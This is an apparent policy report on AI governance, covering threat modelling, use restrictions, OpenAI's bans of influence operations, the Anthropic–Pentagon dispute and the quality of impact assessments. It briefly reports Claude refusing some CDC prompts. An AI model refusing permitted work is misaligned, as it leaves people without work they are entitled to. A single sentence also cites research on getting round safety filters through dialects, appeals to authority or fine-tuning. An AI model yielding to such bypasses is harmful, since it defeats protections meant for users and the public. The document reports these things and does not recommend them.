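A recent experiment on security testing is more encouraging. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), 20 testers who could use a language model found an average of 9.4 serious flaws each, compared with 4.1 for 20 matched testers who could not. The unaided group still found 16 flaws that the other group missed, 11 of them serious. These results may not carry over to threat modelling, because testers attack a finished system and threat modellers work from its design. The city would be wise to use reviewers with and without a language model, and to test the finished assistant even if its threat model looks complete.

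### Whether incidents fall

Finding more threats does not necessarily reduce incidents. The best evidence on incidents comes from *The Battle for New York*, a field study by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. In 2017, the researchers taught 25 of its staff a threat modelling method adapted from military planning. Staff identify the asset their work most depends on, then what that asset needs to function and who could take that away.

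The training lasted an hour, and participants then took an average of 37 minutes to apply the method to their own jobs. They proposed 147 countermeasures and considered 64% of them new or an improvement on existing defences. Thirty days later, 20 of the 25 were still using the method regularly. Over 120 days, the measures the city adopted blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and led staff to fix three vulnerable web servers.

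The city had put these measures in places it had not previously monitored, so the researchers could link each blocked attempt to a new defence. But the study had no comparison group, and some attempts might have failed anyway. Extra staff time or an ordinary security audit might have exposed the same blind spots. The study also used a method other than STRIDE and covered a whole organisation's defences rather than the design of an AI system.

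None of the AI studies described above counted a system's incidents after it went into use. The New York researchers counted attacks, so even their results do not show whether threat modelling reduces rights harms such as wrongly delayed payments.

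## Restrictions on use and how they are enforced

Threat modelling focuses mostly on attackers, but a paying customer can also use a system to cause harm. A use restriction is a limit on what people may do with a system, set by a contract, a licence or the technology itself. A restriction protects people only if someone can detect a breach and has the power to respond.

### Six kinds of restriction

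The main kinds run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Restriction | Who can detect a breach | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Documented intended use | Anyone who compares the use with the document | Complain, or alert a regulator if a law applies |
| Acceptable use policy | The provider, if it runs the model on its own servers | Warn the user, limit queries or close the account |
| Licence with behavioural clauses | Usually outsiders who happen to notice | Tell the developer, which can try to sue |
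| Procurement contract | Either party, if it can see the logs or inspect the system | Claim damages or end the contract |
| Customer vetting | The provider, before it grants access | Refuse the customer |
| Technical limit | The operator, from blocked requests | Rely on the software to block the action |

Documenting a system's intended use often doesn't legally bind anyone. Developers publish model cards, short documents that list a model's intended and out-of-scope uses, but Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, points out that these are not enforceable contracts. An acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, is binding because the developer includes it in its terms of service or licence. In the EU, such a policy may also help keep a system out of the high-risk category if the provider's marketing doesn't contradict it.

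A procurement contract can restrict both sides. The city could bar the software company from training other models on benefit applications, and the company could bar the city from using the assistant for policing. Each would need evidence to enforce its clause, so the contract also needs to specify who keeps the logs and who may read them. Klyman notes that developers' contracts with commercial customers are usually not public, so outsiders may not know which uses a developer has allowed.

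Customer vetting means checking who a customer is and what it plans to do before giving it access. This can prevent harm that an account ban would only interrupt. But the provider has to rely largely on what the customer tells it, and an honest customer can later change its plans.

Technical limits, such as keeping the benefits assistant away from the payment system, don't depend on anyone's honesty. However, software can only test for what it can detect, and it often also blocks legitimate work. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

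### Purpose-based access control

Purpose-based access control is a technical limit that checks why someone wants data, in addition to the ordinary checks of who is asking and what they want to do with it. *Messaging with Purpose Limitation* (2021) gives the example of a health record that is open "for the purpose of individual treatment" but closed for drug research.

The data's owner first arranges purposes in a hierarchy, with narrower purposes under broader ones. The owner then gives each piece of data a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones, an arrangement that *Purpose-based access policy on provenance and data algebra* (2019) also uses. Every request must state its purpose. If A is the allowed set and D is the prohibited set, the rule is:

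grant a request with purpose p only if p falls under some purpose in A and under no purpose in D

Here, "falls under" means that p is the same as the listed purpose or a narrower kind of it. Suppose the city applies this rule to the assistant's log. It allows "running the benefits service" and prohibits "judging caseworkers' performance", which is one part of running the service:

| Stated purpose | Under an allowed purpose? | Under a prohibited purpose? | Result |
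|---|---|---|---|
| Find out why an application was delayed | Yes | No | Granted |
| Rank caseworkers by speed | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Help a police inquiry | No | No | Refused |

The rule follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, under which anything not explicitly permitted is denied, so the city did not have to list policing as prohibited. The prohibited set is still useful because it lets the city permit a broad purpose and exclude specific uses from it.

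The rule has a gap, however. A manager could state his purpose only as "running the benefits service", which is allowed and is too broad to fall under the prohibited purpose. The program would grant the request, and he could then rank his staff. To prevent this, the city should also refuse any stated purpose broad enough to include a prohibited one, so that people have to be specific.

A more serious weakness is that the stated purpose may be false. A caseworker who wants her former partner's new address can select "check an application" from the menu, and the program cannot check her motive. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) explains why an audit only partly solves this. People can take the same action for different purposes, so an auditor who sees that a doctor opened a record cannot be sure why. The auditor can prove a violation only when no permitted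 purpose could explain the action.

If the caseworker's former partner had not applied for anything, she could not have been checking his application, and her misuse would be clear from the log. But if the office had assigned her his application, the log would look the same whether she was checking his rent or memorising his address.

The city can make lying about purpose harder by having the software infer the purpose from the tasks it has assigned, instead of asking for it. A caseworker could then open only the applications on her own list. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) describes earlier research that ties purposes to workflows and business processes in this way. The office should also avoid assigning staff the applications of people they know.

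*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, which can use tools such as email and databases. It describes a mechanism that turns the user's current request into a short-lived certificate limiting which of its tools the agent may use. If a caseworker asks an agent to check an application, the agent can't send an email, even if it has general permission to send them. But the certificate covers only the agent's immediate action and does not prove that people later use the data properly.

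*Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (2026) distinguishes three strengths of protection for secrets such as passwords and keys. A system can make an unintended use impossible, refuse it when someone attempts it, or only identify who did it afterwards. The paper also separates what a mechanism permits from what its owner intended. A key that opens every new application lets a caseworker read her neighbour's application, though the city never intended that. Logs are therefore necessary even with good access controls, but they help only after someone has misused the data.

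### What developers prohibit

Klyman compared the acceptable use policies of 30 developers of foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. As of April 2024, the policies together contained 127 different restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69, while the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six.

| Prohibited content | Policies that explicitly ban it (of 30) |
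|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 26 |
| Harassment and abuse | 26 |
| Privacy violations | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |

All 30 policies also ban illegal content in general, so a short list of specific bans does not necessarily make a policy permissive. But the general ban does not cover harmful uses that the law permits, which can include surveillance. The figures are also more than two years old, and developers can change their policies at any time. In January 2024, OpenAI reportedly deleted a line that banned "military and warfare" uses.

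Developers that let people download their models listed slightly more restrictions than those that did not, with an average of 24.5 against 20. Klyman suggests this may be partly because a ban burdens a developer less when the developer can't enforce it. That is plausible, but the difference is small compared with the variation within each group, and many developers of downloadable models have no policy.

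Differences between policies make enforcement harder for cloud companies that offer many developers' models. Amazon Web Services sold access to models from Anthropic and at least five other developers, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of theirs on fewer than 60% of the 127 categories. To enforce all of these policies, Amazon would have to build a different set of checks for each. Klyman found little evidence that such companies do so.

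Developers rarely publish how they enforce their restrictions, so little is known about it. At the time of Klyman's study, the EU AI Act required developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies but not to enforce them. Chinese rules did require providers to act against users who broke the law, for example by limiting or ending their service.

Stricter enforcement also has drawbacks. A provider has to read more of what its users write, which is a privacy risk. If the software company monitored every prompt to the benefits assistant, its staff could see applicants' incomes. Strict enforcement can also penalize researchers who try to make a model misbehave in order to find its flaws. Klyman cites a study in which none of seven major developers fully exempted such research from its policy.

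### OpenAI's account bans

Providers that run a model on their own servers can monitor how people use it and block their access. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two covert influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian.

The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and they used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. The Iranian operation used seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia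 influence ops busted* (2026).

OpenAI already blocked access from Russia, but the operators got around this with VPNs, which can hide a user's location. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian, Iranian ChatGPT Influence Operations* (2026) adds that they mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content. A filter that blocked requests for propaganda would therefore have missed most of what they did, because writing a report for one's boss is ordinary office work. OpenAI could recognise the purpose only by looking at the wider operation.

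The bans took a useful tool away from the operators, and OpenAI passed information to the authorities. But the operators had already published articles and claimed to have placed false stories in the news. They could also open new accounts or switch to a model that nobody monitors. *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI had banned another group of Russian accounts, which had promoted pro-Russian views with a fake "sovereignty" index. No public measure exists of how many such operations OpenAI misses, so its announcements can't show how well the policy works overall.

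Hosting a model does not guarantee control over it either. Klyman cites research in which users got around safety filters with unusual dialects or appeals to authority, and other research in which customers weakened a hosted model's safeguards by training it further through the developer's service.

### Licences for downloadable models

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, loses these options because anyone can then run the model on their own computer. The developer can't see the prompts and has no account to close, but it can still attach conditions to the licence.

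*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argued for licences that let developers legally restrict how others use their work. These are now called Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reported that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted them by the end of 2023.

The following year, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Almost 650,000 had a licence. Behavioural licences covered 12.1%, apparently of the licensed models, which would be about 79,000. Open-source licences without behavioural restrictions covered 61.5%. An earlier study had put the share of behavioural licences at over 20%, so their share may have fallen even though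 their number has grown, but the two studies may have counted differently.

The researchers also ran a website where developers could build their own licence from 10 mandatory and 15 optional clauses. People used it to create 308 licences in 14 months. They often chose clauses against deception and disinformation, and less often clauses about warfare, injury or death. The researchers think this is because people find it harder to imagine a text generator causing physical harm.

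Finding out whether anyone obeys these clauses is much harder than counting them. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking compliance as "severely lacking". Existing programs can detect that a product contains particular code, but not what the product does to people. Fingerprints hidden in a model, or watermarks in its output, may eventually help trace where a text or image came from, but someone would still have to recognise that the use broke the licence.

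A developer that discovers a breach may not be able to do much about it. These licences rely on copyright, and Klyman explains that it is unclear whether copyright protects a trained model. One legal analysis he cites argues that developers can't sue people who received the model from someone else. Suppose a developer bans surveillance, a company downloads the model and builds it into a camera system, and a police force buys the cameras. If that analysis is right, the developer would have no claim against the police.

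Supporters of open-source software object that a model with use restrictions isn't open source, because open source by definition includes the freedom to run a program for any purpose. Restrictions can also cause confusion when a product combines several models, each with its own list of banned uses.

Behavioural licences are still worth having when the likely users are companies. Klyman expects most companies to comply because their lawyers want to avoid the risk, and most individuals have no wish to do what the licence forbids. But these licences offer almost no protection against someone who intends to cause harm. A developer worried about such people has to remove the dangerous ability before release or keep the model on its own servers.

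### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government can be the hardest customer to restrict because it can run a model on its own secure systems and has powers that other customers don't. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tested whether a developer can hold a government to limits on use.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for the defence department's work was looser than its commercial policy and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two prohibitions.

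On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from defence work, or invoke a law to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

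Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, it argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

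The department replied that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the department, wrote that the company had asked for an approval role in operations. He later explained that Anthropic had suggested the department call it in real time if it needed an exception. He also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed a brief supporting the government. AFPI's Joel Thayer made the democratic argument that those most accountable to the American people should set the terms of war. He said a company can decline the government's business but can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

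This is a strong argument about who should decide, but it answers Anthropic's concern about surveillance less well, because the people under surveillance may never learn of it and so can't hold anyone accountable. Legislation would set such limits better than a private contract, because it would bind every supplier and a court could enforce it. Until such a law exists, a contract may be the only limit beyond current law.

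In practice, Anthropic had very little control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not access, change or shut down a model after delivering it, so it would probably not have known if the department had secretly used Claude for mass surveillance. Anthropic could have enforced its limits better by keeping a way to monitor and disable the model, but that would have made Michael's warning true, and a military has good reason to reject software that its supplier can switch off in the middle of an operation.

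### Two conflicting rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, as the legal journalist Roger Parloff explains. The courts reached opposite results:

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | A procurement law on sabotage of national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
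| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the government, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The department had "ample support" for finding a security risk |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that this definition covers secret attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The department had also failed to explain why milder measures would not work. It didn't seem to fear sabotage, because a day after the formal designation Michael emailed Anthropic to say they were "very close" to a deal.

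The appeals court gave the department much more freedom to judge the risk. Its majority held that continuing to build Claude into the department's systems presented a national security risk under the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* adds that the majority found no breach of the Constitution and considered it Hegseth's responsibility to weigh the risks of a new technology. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges had focused on how unpredictable AI is at a hearing in May, and one called it "a fundamental black box".

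The different laws explain only part of the disagreement, because the courts also disagreed about whether the government had violated the Constitution. The unpredictability of AI gives the department a reason to distrust a model it can't inspect, and it was also Anthropic's reason for not wanting Claude to make lethal decisions. But it does not explain why the department would distrust Anthropic's model more than a competitor's. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left its distrust of the company as the only explanation.

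Neither ruling requires the department to accept Anthropic's limits. Even Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that many others had never raised such concerns. A developer can therefore refuse to take part in a use it considers dangerous, but it can't prevent that use if a competitor will supply a similar model. The courts are deciding how severely the government may punish a developer for refusing. Severe punishment would discourage other companies from setting limits at all.

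On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse's reason was that the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

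## Whether organisations carry out the reviews, and how well

A provider can cut off a customer only after someone decides that a use is unacceptable. Ideally, an organisation makes that decision in a review before deployment. The evidence on whether organisations do these reviews properly includes interviews with people who build and use AI in Europe, a regulator's reading of 79 data protection impact assessments, Canada's public records, and what US agencies published around a deadline in April 2026. None of it comes from a random sample of AI systems.

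### Interviews in five EU countries

The most direct evidence about rights comes from *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). Between summer 2024 and early 2025, its researchers held 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. They spoke to providers, deployers and experts about AI used in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits.

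None of the providers or deployers in the study assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical problems, and legal or business risks, and some also checked for bias. They rarely considered the rights most specific to their field. Nobody mentioned the right to education when working in education, or the presumption of innocence when working in law enforcement. One system in the study was software that assesses children's reading. Its provider could protect the children's data perfectly and still harm a child whose school holds her back because of a wrong score.

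The interviewees relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks. FRA warns that the people overseeing a system may trust it too much or miss its mistakes.

Interviewees also disagreed about which systems the AI Act treats as high-risk. Some classified the same system differently, perhaps because they knew different amounts about the system or the Act. Some thought their system qualified for the filter, the exemption for minor tasks. A 2023 Applied AI review, which FRA cites, examined more than 100 systems used by companies and rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not classify the other 40%. That review came before the Act's final text, and the European Commission published its draft guidelines after FRA's interviews, so some of this confusion may have cleared up.

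These interviews can't show how common good reviews are across Europe. More importantly, the rights assessments the researchers asked about were not yet compulsory, and many interviewees were waiting for guidance. The study is therefore evidence of what organisations do voluntarily, which may change once the duties apply in December 2027. More providers and deployers knew about the risk of discrimination than in FRA's similar study in 2020, but FRA found that they did not necessarily assess or reduce it any better as a result.

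### Data protection assessments in EU bodies

DPIAs are a better test of what a legal duty achieves, because organisations have had to do them for years. The EU's own institutions and agencies follow a separate data protection regulation with very similar rules on DPIAs. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces that regulation, surveyed 72 of these bodies in 2024 and found that 41 had carried out only one DPIA or none, while three had done more than 20 (García Sánchez, 2024, *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024*).

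A body without a DPIA has not necessarily broken the law, since the duty covers only high-risk uses of personal data and a small agency may have none. The contents of the DPIAs are more informative than whether a body has one. The EDPS asked each body for the last two DPIAs in which it had decided not to consult the EDPS, or the last ten in the case of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council's secretariat, and received 79 in total.

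| Finding | DPIAs (of 79) |
|---|---|
| Did not properly assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms | 37 |
| Lacked the minimum content on necessity and proportionality | 15 |
| Recorded some input from the data protection officer | 45 |
| Recorded that the body had consulted representatives of the people affected | 3 |

Nearly half therefore fell short on the main subject of a DPIA. One reason was that the bodies relied too much on information security methods, which deal with failures such as data leaks. The EDPS reminded them that a process can also affect people when it works as planned.

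Many bodies gave risks numerical scores without explaining how they arrived at them. Some identified a risk and then ignored it in the rest of the assessment. One DPIA referred to "possible measures" without naming any. Several DPIAs left out risks that the same body had already identified in the short check that decides whether a DPIA is necessary. García Sánchez often blames the templates for these faults. The best results came from checklists with full written instructions and examples, especially those that required a reason for each ticked box.

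Several bodies had never consulted the EDPS because they judged that their measures had always reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The EDPS received fewer consultations than the small number it had expected.

García Sánchez marked these conclusions as preliminary, and they concern all kinds of personal data processing, not only AI. The sample also leaves out any cases that bodies referred to the regulator, which might have been among their more careful assessments. Still, the legal duty has had some effect, as the EU bodies had completed only 17 DPIAs by the previous survey in 2020 and 242 by 2024.

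### Canada's published assessments

Canadian federal departments must publish their AIAs, so outsiders can count them. New automated decision systems have had to comply with the directive since 1 April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

Four years later, in spring 2024, researchers writing in The Conversation counted 18 published AIAs. Their independent register listed 303 uses of AI by government agencies in Canada. Kaye reports that by August 2024 the number of AIAs had risen to 22, nearly half of them for systems at the immigration department.

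The directive doesn't cover the many government AI systems that play no part in administrative decisions, and it may not cover systems that were already running in April 2020. Dividing 18 by 303 therefore doesn't show that departments comply 6% of the time. According to The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’*, internal government reviewers warned that the rules were not broad enough. The government widened the directive's scope in 2023.

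The government's AI register, first published in November 2025, gives a better idea of how many systems there are. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 organisations in the federal government. Roughly 160 of the systems (about 39%) were already in production, and 88 (about 21%) used personal information.

Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. A chatbot that searches office manuals would not need an AIA, but staff can also use an internal system to make decisions about the public. One entry describes a tool that picks out "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers. So the register doesn't contain enough information to tell whether 22 AIAs is a reasonable total or only a small part of what the directive requires.

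Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, notes that AIAs are meant to be on the government's open data portal "(and some are)", and suggests that the register link to them. This simple change would help, because anyone could then look for decision-making systems with no link. The register would also need to include systems that the public doesn't already know about. For the first version, officials used existing sources, including AIAs, answers to parliamentary questions and access to information requests. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* set a deadline of the end of 2026 for a second version.

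Departments are still publishing AIAs. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* includes one from November 2024 for the border agency's remote reporting program. The Government of Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) is another, published in March, for a virtual assistant that helps staff handle public servants' pay.

### The US deadline of April 2026

US federal agencies faced a stricter rule. They had to meet a set of requirements by 3 April 2026 or stop using the system. The White House's Office of Management and Budget had set the deadline a year earlier in memorandum M-25-21.

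The memorandum applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes what an agency must do before it uses such a system. The agency must test the system and write an impact assessment covering its intended purpose, expected benefit, data quality, costs, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency also has to train staff, monitor the system and let people appeal.

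An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements that would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. Small, temporary pilots are also exempt from the full set if the officer approves and tracks them.

M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration, which had many of the same requirements but gave affected people more protection. Under the earlier rules, agencies had to give public notice in plain language, look for and reduce discrimination, and let people opt out of some AI decisions. Agencies now have to document possible effects on civil rights and let people appeal after a decision.

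FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports what happened when journalists contacted 28 agencies and checked their public lists of AI systems. These are some of the results:

| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact systems in use, and retired four others or moved them back to the stage before deployment |
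| Labor | Said it had paused or ended every system that fell short, and listed one high-impact system, which removes personal details from data |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but listed its independent review as unfinished |
| State | Retired one high-impact system after a pilot, and gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Relabelled two high-impact systems, both Microsoft Copilot products, as not high-impact |
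| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact, and had not met all the requirements for its one high-impact system in use |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice and Transportation | Published no update and did not reply |

The withdrawals at Veterans Affairs suggest that a fixed deadline can make an agency reconsider systems it already uses. However, moving a system back to pre-deployment also exempted it from the requirements, so the agency may only have postponed meeting them.

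The relabelling is harder to judge. An agency that uses Copilot only to draft emails does not base important decisions on it. The Energy Department may therefore have corrected a mistake, or it may have chosen the label that meant less work. An outsider would have to know what its staff use Copilot for to tell which.

An agency that published nothing may still have done the reviews, but the public had no way to check. This matters most at Homeland Security, whose agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by searching a database. A partial government shutdown had left the department with limited staff for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that this was no excuse because the deadline was known well in advance.

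FedScoop's findings rest on what agencies reported about themselves in April 2026. A completed field shows that an agency did the paperwork, but not whether it tested the system well. The problem also predates M-25-21. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which nearly half of federal agencies had not published the required list of their AI systems, although they demonstrably used machine learning.

### Why organisations go easy on themselves

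Governments reasonably let organisations review their own systems, because the effects of a new system are often unknown and hard to measure, and the people who build or buy it usually know the most about it. But those people also tend to want to use it. Several EU bodies that assessed their own safeguards had never found them inadequate.

An organisation also gains by describing its system in a way that avoids the rules. Suppose a company thinks only about money. Classifying a high-risk system too low pays off if

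chance of being caught × penalty < cost of complying

To use invented figures, if compliance costs €200,000 and the penalty is €1 million, a dishonest classification saves money on average when the chance of being caught is below 20%. Few companies would reason so coldly, though. Most wrong classifications probably begin with genuine doubt, which people tend to settle in the way that saves them work. FRA's interviews suggest that such doubt is common.

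Public agencies may not face a fine. Their penalty is more likely to be embarrassment or a lost court case, and their chance of being caught depends largely on how much they publish.

Vague descriptions help an organisation for the same reason. Das and colleagues found that Canadian departments tend to present their AI systems as reliable tools for staff instead of as part of decisions that someone could challenge. One system checks identity documents from people applying for a Social Insurance Number. According to its entry, it does this "when certain criteria are met". Das and colleagues think this phrase plays down the risk of errors from poor images or new kinds of fraud.

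However, a narrow description can be honest if the software is just as narrow. Reviewers can check this only by examining the system as well as its description.

### Late reviews and missing expertise

Many reviews take place after an organisation has made its main choices. Veterans Affairs had to document its safeguards for 90 systems it was already using, including ones that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. By then an agency has paid for the software, trained staff to use it and built routines around it. A reviewer who objects is asking colleagues to give all that up, which may mean delays for patients.

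Reviews are also late because officials don't know when to do them. Langevin reports that agencies and their suppliers struggle to work out when in a purchase to assess risk. In Canada, a department can wait to publish its AIA until most of the design is settled. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper, lists the timing of publication among the directive's challenges.

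Some EU bodies carry out a DPIA even when the law doesn't require one, because it helps them design a process that uses personal data more carefully. The DPIA helps only if they start it early enough to change the design.

The people who fill in the forms often know little about rights. IT departments did most of the early Canadian AIAs. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials in charge of the AIA, told Kaye that technical experts with no background in law or human rights may be ill-equipped to do one. The EU bodies that treated a DPIA as a security exercise probably had the same difficulty. People look for the risks they have learned to recognise, so a security engineer is more likely to notice weak passwords than a missing legal basis.

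The organisation may also depend on its supplier for information. Outside companies developed about 38% of the systems in Canada's register, and Microsoft supplied 46 of those systems. Das and colleagues found that some entries for commercial products barely describe the data or the users. García Sánchez warns EU bodies not to simply copy their service providers' documents when choosing safeguards.

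Hiring consultants does not solve this. Some EU bodies had outsourced their DPIAs, but every example of good practice that the EDPS identified came from a DPIA done in-house. Staff know the work being assessed, although consultants may know the method better.

### Reviewers with little power

Even a good reviewer may be unable to stop a project. The EDPS found that data protection officers' advice was useful in several DPIAs, but in others the organisation did not consider it or overruled it. In 34 of the 79 DPIAs, there was no record of the officer's input.

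Under M-25-21, the reviewer must not have worked on the system but still belongs to the agency that wants to use it. The chief AI officer can also waive the review. The Energy Department waived it for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. Skipping the review probably did little damage because the tool is not high-impact, but the same officer could waive the review of a more dangerous system. Langevin found that some chief AI officers combine the role with unrelated duties and have little support.

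Small agencies may not have a working process. Langevin gives the example of the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which was still developing its rules on waivers and its procedure for high-impact AI. The agency works in criminal justice, where a mistake can affect someone's liberty.

Outsiders could make up for some of this if they could read the reviews, as Canadian immigration lawyers have done with some AIAs. But only eight of the EU bodies in the EDPS survey had a policy of publishing their DPIAs. The AI Act will not always require organisations to publish the full results of their self-assessments either. Organisations have good reason to keep some details secret, such as weaknesses an attacker could use, but they can remove those and publish the rest.

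The result tends to be what sociologists of law call symbolic compliance, in which an organisation sets up the visible parts of a safeguard, such as a policy, a form and a responsible officer, but makes the same decisions as before. This can happen without cynicism, because staff on a deadline fill in the template they are given and their managers take the completed form as proof that the risk is under control.

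Das and colleagues worry that Canada's register could become "a performative compliance exercise". Departments describe in detail what their software can do, but rarely explain how staff learn to recognise its mistakes or when they should overrule it. The study covered only what departments wrote, so some may train their staff well without mentioning it.

One sign of a genuine review process is that it sometimes ends with a refusal, a major change or a request for outside help. If an organisation has never referred a case to its regulator, that could mean its reviews are not genuine or that it has few risky projects. The regulator would need to read some of its assessments to find out which.

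### The case for self-assessment

Despite these failures, governments have reasons to keep self-assessment. A poor first assessment can still teach an organisation something, and it leaves a record that others can learn from. The EDPS could work out which templates produce good assessments only because it had 79 DPIAs to compare.

Organisations also seem to improve with practice. Deshaies told Kaye that the quality of Canadian AIAs had risen in the five years since the process began. Departments don't have to work with his team, but he thinks those that do produce stronger assessments. His colleague Dawn Hall said that the immigration department's AIAs had improved since it brought in people from more disciplines. Both officials help run the AIA and have an interest in its success, but their explanation fits the EDPS's findings about missing expertise. Several of FRA's interviewees also expected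 the AI Act to help them build better products by making them assess risks more effectively.

FRA concludes that self-assessment matters but works only with independent oversight by bodies that have enough money, staff and expertise in rights. Article 77 of the AI Act provides for some of this oversight. It lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights demand the documents they need for their work and, in some situations, ask for technical tests of a high-risk system.

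Canada instead has outside experts check the AIA and its supporting documents for technical soundness and ethical problems, through a peer review described in its guide for departments (Government of Canada, 2025). The experts should catch unexplained scores and missing risks. They are less likely to notice when staff do something different from what the documents describe, unless they also visit the office or test the system.

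Partial oversight can change an organisation's incentives. The EDPS read 79 DPIAs, about a third of the 242 that EU bodies had carried out. If a company expects a regulator to examine one in three classifications and to recognise a false one, it would put its chance of being caught at 33%. In the earlier example, that chance is high enough to make an honest classification cheaper than a false one.

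Regulators may struggle to reach such a rate with thousands of companies instead of 72 public bodies. FRA notes that some data protection authorities already lack the resources for their existing duties, and the AI Act gives many of them more duties. Authorities also can't learn about a system from an assessment that nobody wrote. An authority with time for only a few cases should therefore spend some of that time on systems whose owners say they don't need a review, including those that an organisation has recently relabelled.

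## Whether the reviews change systems and reduce harm

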